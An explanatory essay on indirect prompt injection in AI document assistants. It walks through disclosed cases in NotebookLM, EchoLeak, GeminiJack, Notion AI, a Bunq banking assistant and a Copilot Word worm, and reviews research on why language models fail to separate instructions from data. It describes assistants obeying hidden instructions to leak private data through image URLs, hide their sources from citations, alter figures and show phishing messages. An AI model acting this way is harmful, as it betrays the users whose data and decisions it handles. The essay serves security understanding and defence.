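# Prompt injection in AI document assistants: why no reliable defence is known and how far their answers can be trusted

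## How text in a document can steer an AI assistant

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes something that the software's developer meant the model to treat as data, such as a paragraph to translate or a report to summarise, and the model acts on it as an instruction. Nobody has yet found a way to rule this out. The problem is most serious for applications that take in material written by strangers. These include many document assistants, which use a language model to summarise files and retrieved text or answer questions about them.

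Google's NotebookLM is one of these. The company renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026, as Woodward announced in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (2026). It is a notebook-style tool, which answers from a set of sources that the user has collected. According to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, these can be PDFs, Word files, spreadsheets, web pages, images, audio recordings or YouTube videos. A free user can add 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, so a notebook can hold 25 million words, far more than its owner will read.

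Suppose a buyer has asked three suppliers, A, B and C, to bid for a contract. The buyer uploads the three bids to a notebook-style tool, adds a private note with the company's budget ceiling, and asks which bid offers the best value. Bidder C has put a sentence in its PDF telling any AI system to favour Bidder C. That sentence is an injected instruction, which means text that an attacker has put in a document, whether or not a human reader can see it.

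### From file to answer

The tool first converts each file into plain text. For PDFs, a typical pipeline takes the text layer, the characters stored in the file behind the visible page. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, uses such a pipeline. According to Google, NotebookLM keeps only the text of a web page and only the transcript of a video. Files imported from Google Drive also resynchronise every few minutes, so someone else with edit access can change the text after the user has checked it.

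Next the tool cuts the text into passages. The first version of a regulatory compliance system in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses passages of 500 to 800 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The size is a compromise because large passages make the relevant point hard to find and small ones break up the meaning, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the security of such systems. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

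When the buyer asks a question, the tool turns the question into a vector too and looks for the stored passages with the nearest vectors, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A second model may re-rank these passages, and the tool keeps the best few. The scores measure how well a passage fits the question, regardless of who wrote it.

The software then combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the selected passages and the buyer's question into one long input. In the compliance system, the selected passages total 15,000–25,000 tokens, which works out to roughly 20 to 50 passages. The model continues this input, and the continuation is the answer. The whole method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

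So an injected instruction has no effect unless a question brings up the passage that contains it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) treats this as the bottleneck of the attack, and its experiments showed that hostile text can reliably come up as the best match for a target question even among many harmless documents. Bidder C has an even easier task, because the buyer's question is about the bids and will bring up passages from C's file anyway, and C can guess roughly what a buyer will ask.

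Some applications skip retrieval and give the model whole files, so an injected instruction reaches the model without having to be selected first. Google's developer interface accepts PDFs of up to 1,000 pages, according to Google's *Document understanding*, and Claude accepts up to 600 pages per request, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*.

Either way, the developer's instructions, the buyer's question and the text of the bids reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts, as described in *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a software library that runs language models. The application supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and the library converts the list into one sequence, often with special tokens marking where each message starts. The documentation describes the result as "still just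 a sequence of tokens". Training teaches the model to respond differently to the different roles, but nothing in the model's design stops words in a document from influencing the output as an instruction would. The separation therefore depends on how well the model has learned to treat the roles differently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the role a model assigns to text depends more on how the text sounds than on its label.

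### Text that nobody can see on the page

Bidder C could print its instruction in ordinary black type on page 140 and count on the buyer not reading that far. It could also hide the instruction so that no reader of the page would see it. A PDF stores characters along with commands for drawing them, and software can extract the characters without checking whether the page displays them. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes nine general ways of hiding text in PDFs and web pages. White type on a white background is the most common. Others include type too small to notice, text underneath an image, text beyond the edge of the page, and fonts that draw one character where the file stores another.

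Hidden text can reach even a model that works from pictures of the pages, which show only what a person would see, because the model often receives the extracted text as well. Google gives its Gemini 3 models both the page images and the text embedded in a PDF, and Anthropic likewise supplies an image of each page with the extracted text. The model can thus receive two versions of Bidder C's offer, a picture without the instruction and a text with it. Which hidden text gets through depends on the extraction software. Murray reports that some text missed by a standard PDF converter still reached ChatGPT.

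Extraction can also destroy evidence that text was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that once software has flattened a PDF into plain text, the positions, colours and fonts can be lost, leaving a detector (a separate program that looks for injected instructions) with only the wording. The wording of hidden text is often less suspicious than its formatting. For example, a sentence calling Bidder C the strongest candidate is normal in a sales document unless it is in invisible type.

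Converting a document for use by a model can also remove visual formatting without any warning. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) compared three ways of converting 68 documents. All three kept a similar share of the text that stated requirements, between 61% and 67%, but only one still recorded which requirements the author had visually emphasised. Every converter returned well-formed output on every document, and none reported anything missing. The experiment covered honest emphasis rather than attacks, but the same kind of information about how text looked on the page would have revealed hidden text.

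Developers can strip hidden text during conversion. The pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* has an optional step that does this for web content, but it preserves visible text, so it would not remove the visible instruction on page 140.

### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a passage but followed an instruction inside it instead. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) observed that developers were building products by joining users' text onto prewritten instructions. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that exploits the same practice.

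Those early examples were direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application types the hostile text, perhaps to get around the developer's rules or to make the model reveal its system prompt. Five months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in a document, email or web page for someone else's assistant to read. The user is then the victim, and the attacker needs no access to the application. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), the indirect form is also worse because a single poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and because a filter that inspects only what users type will miss it.

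Some cases are borderline because the user chooses the source but somebody else controls its text. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it in themselves, and NotebookLM accepts pasted text as a source. NotebookLM's Deep Research feature can also find sources on its own. It can browse hundreds of websites for one question, and the user can import all the results without opening any of them.

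A document is untrusted unless someone the user has reason to trust controls all of its content. By this standard, all three bids are untrusted. The buyer has no particular reason to suspect any of the suppliers, but each has an interest in the answer and had full control of its own file.

Prompt injection is still unsolved. According to the internet company Akamai, it remains first in the 2026 edition of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranking of the main risks in applications built on language models.

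### Three harms

Bidder C's instruction could hurt the buyer in three ways, which are worth keeping apart because they depend on different features of the tool.

Injected text can distort the answer itself. The tool might rank C first, overstate A's price, or leave out a clause that lets C raise its fees after a year. This requires only a model that writes answers. Greshake and colleagues warned early on that attackers could make a model produce arbitrarily wrong summaries or hide particular facts and sources, while the output still sounded as if its citations supported it. They expected the risk to grow where users have trouble verifying the information, for example in large documents. Omissions seem especially hard to catch, because the buyer can check every citation, find each one accurate, and still not learn about the missing clause.

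Private data can also leak. The notebook contains A's and B's prices and the buyer's budget ceiling, all of which C would like to know. Sending such data to the attacker is called exfiltration, and it can happen without anyone choosing to send anything. If the model writes the figures into the address of an image in its answer, and the buyer's browser fetches the image, the request carries the figures to whoever runs the server at that address. The attack works only if the model can access private data and the data has a way out of the tool. Removing either condition prevents the leak, but the ranking of the bids may be as distorted as before.

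An assistant with tools can take an action that the user never authorised. For example, one that can send email might write to A and B to turn them down. Notebook-style tools used to be fairly safe from this because they only produced text, but that has started to change. In *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade*, Sood (2026) reported in June that NotebookLM can now write and run code and generate spreadsheets, presentations and other files. Each notebook gets its own cloud-based computing environment, which Google describes as secure. Code running in an isolated environment can do much less than an assistant with access to someone's mailbox, but more than a tool that can only answer questions.

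Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, sees the main danger shifting from bad answers to the chains of real actions that a successful injection can now set off. Fogel made this point in a talk at a 2026 security conference, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Infosecurity Europe*. The point applies to AI agents with wide permissions. For someone comparing bids in a notebook, a bad answer may still be the costliest result, because it can decide who gets the contract.

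### What counts as a reliable defence

Many defences reduce these attacks without ending them. Ahmed and colleagues put three layers of checks around a chatbot to screen the user's input, rank retrieved text below the developer's instructions, and inspect the output. In tests with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, the layers together reduced the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal from 71.4% to 11.3%, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs.

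That is a large improvement and worth having for a buyer, but it is not a reliable defence. A defence is reliable if its protection holds, within a stated bound, against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 11.3% per attempt, ten attempts give the attacker a 70% chance. Even at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. For this reason, some evaluations also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which can be far higher than the success rate per attempt.

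Although Bidder C submits only one bid, it can test as many drafts as it likes beforehand. Anyone can open a notebook-style tool, upload a draft bid alongside two invented competing bids, and see how the tool responds. C can then send the buyer the version that worked.

Attackers who rehearse also undermine the formula's assumption that attempts are independent, mostly to their own advantage. Repeating a failed attack word for word may fail again, in which case the formula overstates the danger. But an attacker who studies the failures and rewrites the text can do considerably better than the formula suggests. Willison argued in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that even if a protection worked in 99% of cases, someone would eventually find an exploit that got through. Attackers can search for the remaining 1% in any human language. Willison added that no number of tests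 can cover every sentence an attacker might write, and that a new version of the model puts earlier results in doubt because it may interpret the same text differently.

The definition includes the words "within a stated bound" because no protection covers everything. Suppose a tool's ordinary software, outside the model, blocked every image and link in an answer. The buyer's figures then could not leave through an image address, whatever Bidder C had written and however often C had rehearsed. The protection would be reliable for that one route, but it would not stop the tool from ranking Bidder C first.

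## Cases in which document assistants were taken over

In April 2024, Google partly fixed a flaw in NotebookLM. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that one customer's entry in an uploaded list could change what the tool displayed and send other people's data to an outside server. He describes the case in *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

### The customer list in NotebookLM

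Rehberger put a made-up customer list in a Google document and loaded it into NotebookLM. One customer, Sarah, had an injected instruction in her description field. In a real company, she could have typed it into her online profile, and an employee could have exported the list much later without reading every field. The attacker controls only that field, and the rest of the file is the company's own data, which is probably why an employee would think the file safe to upload.

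When Rehberger asked NotebookLM to show the customers, the answer included a line specified in the injected instruction. When Rehberger asked about Sarah, the answer also contained an image. The image's URL contained the email address and code of the customer in the row above, and the browser sent both to an outside server when it fetched the image, without the user clicking on anything.

The next test used two files, the customer list and a document with internal sales figures. An instruction in the list was enough to make the assistant send out the US and German sales figures from the other document. This is the more worrying result for a notebook-style tool, because people use such tools to put sources side by side, as in the buyer's notebook.

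Rehberger also pointed out that an attacker could make the tool add fake rows to the list or leave out real ones. The post gives no success rate. The attack worked consistently when Rehberger first reported it, but less reliably about four months later.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Google on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but had not fixed it 132 days later, when Rehberger published. The Google Labs team then contacted Rehberger directly. Rehberger wrote in an update of 19 April 2024 that Google had fixed the leak through images. Willison, in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration*, dates the fix to 18 April.

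Google had already said it had fixed a similar leak in Bard, its chatbot at the time, in which a shared Google document could make the chatbot send out a user's data through an image, as Willison reported in *Hacking Google Bard*. The same kind of leak later turned up in Google AI Studio, a tool for developers. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio data exfiltration now fixed* describes how one poisoned file in a set of staff performance reviews made the tool send out all the other employees' reviews one by one. Google seems to have fixed this kind of leak one product at a time.

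The NotebookLM fix dealt with data exfiltration through images. Rehberger had also advised Google to stop showing clickable links to arbitrary websites, since an injected instruction could make the tool show a link that asked the user to log in again and sent out data when clicked. The update mentions only images. The fix also did not stop injected instructions from distorting the answer, so Bidder C could still try to make the tool invent a weakness in A's bid or leave B out of the comparison.

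Rehberger concluded that users "can't implicitly trust" the responses of such applications when untrusted data is involved, because nobody knows a solution to prompt injection. Implicit trust means acting on an answer without checking it independently of the assistant. The conclusion did not depend on the image leak, so it still held after the fix. Rehberger gave NotebookLM users the stricter advice to upload neither sensitive information nor data from untrusted sources, which would prevent a buyer from using the tool to compare bids.

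In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that injected instructions could manipulate what Gemini told users in Gmail and Google Slides. Google classified both findings as intended behaviour, according to SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*. HiddenLayer also found that when Gemini was asked to summarise one document in Google Drive, it followed instructions in a different document in a shared folder.

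### What Google tells users now

The tool was still an experiment when Rehberger tested it. It is now called Gemini Notebook and is used by more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations, according to Woodward. People can also open their notebooks in the Gemini app, and Google plans to bring them into Search.

Google's help page *Learn about Gemini Notebook* promotes the tool's citations as a source of "accuracy, transparency, and trust". It also warns that the tool can make mistakes and tells users to consult a professional on medical, legal or financial matters. The page does not mention prompt injection. This omission matters because an injected instruction produces errors that favour whoever wrote it, while the accidental errors that the warning covers favour no one in particular.

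Google does explain prompt injection to users of related products. According to its guidance for Gemini in Google Workspace, the company's office suite, Gemini may warn the user, refuse to answer, or answer from the remaining material when it identifies malicious content. Google also asks users to heed warnings, avoid links from untrustworthy sources, and be careful with shared files from unknown senders. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* gives nearly the same advice for the Gemini app.

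This is sensible, but it would not have helped much in Rehberger's scenario, where the file came from the user's own company. The three bidders are not unknown senders either, since the buyer invited them to bid.

A user who suspects an answer can report it to Google with a thumbs-down, but doing so can disclose a buyer's confidential bids. Google collects the associated prompts, sources and outputs, and trained staff may read them. Google can keep reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. It asks users not to include confidential information. Google Workspace accounts are exempt from the human review.

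### Attacks that arrive by email

In the NotebookLM case, the user chose to upload the list, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could be exploited without the user uploading anything. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's data, including the user's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, so anyone who can send an employee an email can put text where Copilot will look for answers. Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found the flaw, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

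The attacker sent one email, which could come from any address. It covered many topics that employees ask about, such as leave of absence, so Copilot was likely to retrieve part of it when the victim later asked an ordinary question about work. The injected instruction then made the model find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into the address of an image, which the victim's browser fetched. Anything in Copilot's input could leak, including the chat history and the files it had retrieved for the question. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open or click on anything from the attacker.

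Microsoft had several protections in place, and the attack got past each of them:

- A detector screened incoming text for injected instructions. It missed the email because the instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient.
- Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing them.
- The web page allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.
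- Copilot normally names the material it has drawn on. The email told its "recipient" not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

The last of these matters most for anyone who relies on citations. The instruction in the email shaped the answer and also made the assistant leave the email out of its references, so a user who checked every reference would not have found it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the findings came out on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use. Ravia notes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

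Aim Labs also sells a product against this type of attack, so its description of EchoLeak as a breakthrough calls for some caution. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, likewise present it as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection in a production system. Willison (2025), in a comment that carries the same title as Ravia's report, was less struck by its novelty and called it an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. The leak through an image was indeed old, while the delivery in an email that nobody had to open was new.​‌

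Six months later, the security company Noma described much the same attack, called GeminiJack, on Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's emails, calendars and documents. It had also affected Google's Vertex AI Search. According to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (9 December 2025), the attacker only had to share a Google document, send a calendar invitation or write an email. When any employee later ran a standard search that brought up the poisoned item, the assistant also used that employee's permissions to look for material such as acquisition plans, and put what it found into an image request. In a company's monitoring software, this would have looked like a normal search and image load.

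Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. It separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both retrieve and index content. Noma reported the problem in May 2025 according to SecurityWeek, or in June according to SC Media. SC Media also reports that the two companies had resolved it by November and that Google has not disclosed the technical details of its fix. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google blocked this particular route for getting data out or made the model less likely to follow such instructions.

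### A CV that leaked a hiring tracker

Asking the user for permission can prevent leaks only if the software waits for the reply. Notion AI, the assistant in the Notion workspace application, did not wait. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes how the security company demonstrated this with a job applicant's CV.

A job applicant's CV was a PDF with an injected instruction in one-point white type underneath a white image. A member of the hiring team uploaded it and asked Notion AI to help update the notes on the candidate in a hiring tracker. Following the injected instruction, the assistant put the tracker's text into an image address and inserted the image into the page. Notion warned the user and asked whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so the data had been sent whether the user agreed or refused. The data included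 salary expectations, feedback on candidates and internal details about the role.

Notion also used a language model to scan uploads for malicious content. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scan, arguing that an injected instruction could also manipulate the scanning model, or could come from a web page, which Notion did not appear to scan. The demonstration is good evidence that the approval step was faulty, but it gives little indication of how often a poisoned CV would have passed the scan.

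PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software makers. The report was closed as "Not Applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion, whose team had apparently not seen the report, put a fix into production that night.

### A bank assistant turned to phishing

An attacker can also harm the user without extracting any data. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security company Blue41 on the AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker transferred €0.02 to the victim and wrote an injected instruction in the payment description. When the victim asked the assistant to show recent transactions, the description entered the model's input.

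The assistant answered with a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to confirm the user's identity. Rehberger had imagined a link of this sort in NotebookLM two years earlier. Such a message is more convincing in a banking app because it comes from the bank's own assistant and can mention real transactions. Customers who have learned to distrust emails claiming to be from their bank have little reason to distrust its app.

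Bunq had filters. In Blue41's tests, the filter flagged a crude injected instruction with high confidence, but an instruction written to resemble an ordinary payment description was hard to tell apart from real transaction data. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's detector in a similar way. In both cases the text looked harmless on its own and became dangerous only once the assistant combined it with the user's question and private data.

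Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with Bunq, including keeping unnecessary payment descriptions away from the model and restricting outgoing links. They report that they and the bank together confirmed that the chosen measures fixed the vulnerability. They do not say how many attacks they tried afterwards, or what kinds, and Blue41 has a commercial interest in a successful outcome. Their report is therefore not good evidence that Bunq's assistant now resists prompt injection in general.

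### Word documents that pass the instruction on

The most recent case, and the one the vendor had not managed to fix, concerns Copilot in Microsoft Word, which can draft or edit a document using other files as source material. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, disclosed it on 28 July 2026 in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026).

Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and attaches it while drafting a financial report. Hidden instructions in the analysis make Copilot change the company's figures in the report and copy the instructions into it. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, the same thing can happen again, without the original file. This resembles a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Researchers had already shown a comparable worm among AI email assistants,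 but Måløy believes this is among the first public demonstrations in documents within a mainstream office suite.

The instructions were in white, eight-point type. Word removes colour and font size before passing a document to the model, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. The outlet also reports that Måløy withheld the exact wording of the attack.

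The second document in the chain is an internal report by an honest colleague, yet it carries the attacker's text. It is therefore as untrusted as the three bids, but the reader has no easy way to know that. This undermines the rule, which many people would find reasonable, of suspecting files from outside and trusting files from colleagues.

Måløy first reported the problem on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. The repairs then went as follows:

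| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a first mitigation, with a new editing feature for Copilot |
| 9 April | The original attack no longer works, but Måløy succeeds the same day with a new instruction that alters financial figures |
| 14 July | Microsoft releases a second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the self-copying, with the newer GPT-5.6 |

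The attack still worked with all of Microsoft's mitigations in place when Måløy published, 144 days after the first report. The first repair stopped the wording that Måløy had submitted but failed against a different wording within a day, a small example of why a test against known attacks can mislead. Måløy does not report how many attempts each success took, so it is unclear from this case whether the newer models made the attack harder.

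Måløy advises Word users to treat outside documents as untrusted, inspect any attachment before using it with Copilot, and check the result before passing it on. Checking the result is probably more useful than inspecting the attachment, since someone who only reads the attachment will miss white text. The attack requires Copilot to process the file. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes that nobody has shown it to work when a user only opens or shares the document.

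### Common features, and the absence of known victims

In all six cases, the attacker supplied a small piece of text and the victim made an ordinary request, such as updating notes or listing transactions. None of the attackers needed the victim's password or access to the victim's account, because the assistant already had that access and used it on the attacker's behalf.

The cases differ in how easily the vendor could repair them. NotebookLM, EchoLeak, GeminiJack and Notion AI all leaked data through an image that the browser fetched, and in each case the vendor closed the leak. Google took about four and a half months to fix NotebookLM and Microsoft took roughly four to fix EchoLeak, while Notion needed less than a day once its own team knew. Ordinary software can block an image request, but the altered figures in Word involve no comparable request to block, because the user has asked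 Copilot to change the document's text.

All six were demonstrations by researchers, not crimes. Blue41 describes its phishing message as part of a controlled demonstration, and Gridinsoft found no public evidence in Måløy's report of attacks on real organisations. Press coverage can make this unclear. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that classifies news stories about AI. Its entry *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classifies one article on the flaw as a hazard, because Google fixed the flaw before any harm occurred. The explanation attached to another article on the flaw includes the phrase "direct harm" in reference to leaked corporate information, although Noma's leak was a proof of concept.

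The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. Microsoft could search its records for signs of EchoLeak because a leak sends a request to an outside server, but a distorted answer leaves no such trace. A finance department that found a wrong figure in a report would probably blame a typing error or an ordinary Copilot mistake, and would have little reason to check the market analysis that someone had attached weeks before.

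## The view that current models cannot be fully secured

Måløy got past both of Microsoft's repairs to Copilot in Word, the second within a day of its release. Many security specialists think no repair can fix this weakness in today's language models, because it comes from the way the models read text, though Microsoft may simply not have found the right repair yet. The specialists usually begin their argument by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, a problem that programmers know how to solve.

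### The fix that databases have

Applications give commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the buyer's company has a web page for looking up suppliers by name. A carelessly written application puts whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks inside an SQL command and sends the command to the database. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command.

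Parameterised queries remove this flaw. The application first sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go. The database parses the command, using SQL's grammar to separate operations from values, and this fixes what the command will do. The name arrives separately and can only fill the placeholder, so if it contains SQL, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none. The defence doesn't depend on recognising hostile input, and knowing exactly how it works doesn't help an attacker, so it is reliable for any value that goes into a placeholder.

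A language model has no such parsing step, and English grammar does not show who is entitled to give orders. The same words, "Rank the bids by total cost", are an instruction when the buyer types them and data when they appear in a bid. The model also has no placeholder that text can fill without affecting anything else. Role labels cannot serve as one, because the model receives them as tokens, like all other text.

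On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no distinction between instructions and data, so David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection in the way that SQL injection can be mitigated. Developers can highlight the data, try to detect attacks, or train models to prioritise instructions, but in David C's view these methods all try to impose that distinction on a technology that does not have it.

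David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The description fits Copilot in the EchoLeak case, where the assistant could read the victim's files and the attacker could not. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always carry some risk. David C therefore advises making attacks less likely and less damaging, being wary of any product that claims to stop them, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

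SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because few websites had dealt with the risk by the time they depended on databases. David C expects the same pattern with AI. Websites could eventually protect themselves with parameterised queries, but AI developers have no equivalent defence.

The NCSC's cautious wording seems right to me, because the "next token" argument does not settle the question by itself. A model that produces one token at a time could still keep an internal record of where each word came from and act on it. Researchers can measure whether models do this.

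### How well models keep instructions and data apart

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, built a test out of harmless questions. In one example, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and a question about what a group of crows is called is added to either the instructions or the paragraph. The model should answer the question if it is in the instructions, but treat it as part of the text if it is in the paragraph. The word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered the question, since the word is unlikely to appear otherwise.

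The separation score is the share of questions that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are in its instructions. A perfect separator scores 100%, and a model that treats instructions and data alike scores 0%.

Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% across 9,160 such items, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family and often did worse, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once. Zverev and colleagues concluded that bigger models and more training data were unlikely to solve the problem.

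These scores make the models look worse than they were. The test put the data in the user's message, where models learn to expect instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4 which block was data, its score rose to 95.3%, although it still answered hundreds of questions it should not have answered. GPT-4 had helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Extra training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it made them less useful. They answered only 50.0% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

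All of these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about the Gemini models behind Google's tools today. The more lasting point is that the failure can happen without an attacker. In one simulation, an assistant had to summarise an email in which a colleague asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the assistant sent the confirmation itself.

Ye and colleagues studied the internal activity of newer models to see why this happens. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use this activity to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained them on ordinary web text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then put messages written by real users under the label for outside material. If the label alone determined the role, the probes should have given the "user" role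 a low probability. In four open models, they still gave it a probability of 76% to 88%, while the probability of the correct role stayed below 20%.

Attacks also worked more often when this misreading was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out a private file while it summarised a web page, the injected instructions that looked least like the user's words to the model succeeded 2% of the time, and those that looked most like them succeeded 70% of the time.

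I find this the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view, because the models went by the style of the text even though the labels were genuine. But a model can mistake the source of an instruction and still refuse it because it resembles a known attack. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one of the models that Ye and colleagues tested. They think this resistance comes from memorising known attacks and expect it to fail against new kinds.

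### A proof that training gives no guarantee

Two papers from 2026 try to use mathematics instead of measurements, and both have authors with ties to OWASP. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that no method working only inside a model of the current type can completely prevent prompt injection. The three offer their proof as an explanation of why prompt injection has stayed at the top of OWASP's list of risks, which one of them helped to develop.

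The proof concerns a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write something to memory. The requirement is that documents with the same meaning always lead to the same control decisions. For example, if Bidder C's bid in plain English does not make the assistant send an email, the same bid must not do so when it is translated into French or has a meaningless string of characters added at the end. The argument that no model can guarantee this combines three claims.

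**Origin is not fully recoverable.** Imagine the best possible guesser, who sees the model's internal representation of some text and has to say whether the text was trusted. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the guesser's chance of error is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text have identical distributions of representations and 1 if these never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, for example, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The error disappears only if there is no overlap at all.

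The developer's instructions and document text certainly overlap at the model's first step, when it looks up a vector for each token. The word "should" gets the same vector in the developer's instructions and in Bidder C's PDF. In later layers, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and the proof assumes without demonstration that the overlap continues. Pant and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A statistical distance between system prompts and users' messages rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 by layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer. However, this distance is not TV and can be small even for two groups that do not overlap at all, so the measurements do not establish the assumption.

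Role labels do not reliably identify where text came from either. Pant and colleagues argue that an attacker can forge them by writing the same markers in a document. That works only against a careless application, since a careful one can make sure that document text never turns into the special tokens. Ye and colleagues' finding that genuine labels can also fail is better support.

**Untrusted text enters the computation that controls behaviour.** At each layer, the model updates its state by taking a weighted sum over the tokens it has read, a step called attention. Part of the sum comes from trusted tokens and part from untrusted ones. In a useful document assistant, the untrusted part cannot be zero at every layer, because an assistant that gave the bids no weight could not compare them. This shows that untrusted text affects the model, but not that the model must obey it.

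**Finite training cannot cover every rewording.** Willison's point about tests also applies to training. An attacker can paraphrase, translate or encode an instruction, or add meaningless characters to it. A model that resists the variants its developers tried may still follow others.

Together, the claims show that training inside a shared system comes with no guarantee. The last step of the proof goes further and concludes that the requirement fails for some untested wording, which does not follow from the claims. A child who has practised a few hundred sums has not proved that she can add any two numbers, but she may well be able to. Attackers succeed so often that nobody should expect a language model to meet the requirement for every wording, but the reason is experience, not the theorem.

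The requirement also differs from what most people mean by preventing prompt injection. An assistant that obeyed every injected instruction, however it was worded, would meet the requirement because it would treat all equivalent documents alike. The proof also covers only control decisions, and ranking the bids is not one under the paper's definition. It therefore applies to an email that the assistant should not have sent, but not to an answer that wrongly puts Bidder C first.

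In the paper's modest behavioural test, Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two open models. Both models refused the harmful request every time, but the attacks changed the length and tone of their replies. Pant and colleagues accept that these changes do not break their requirement in the strict sense, but take them as evidence that untrusted text reaches the computation.

### A proof about filters

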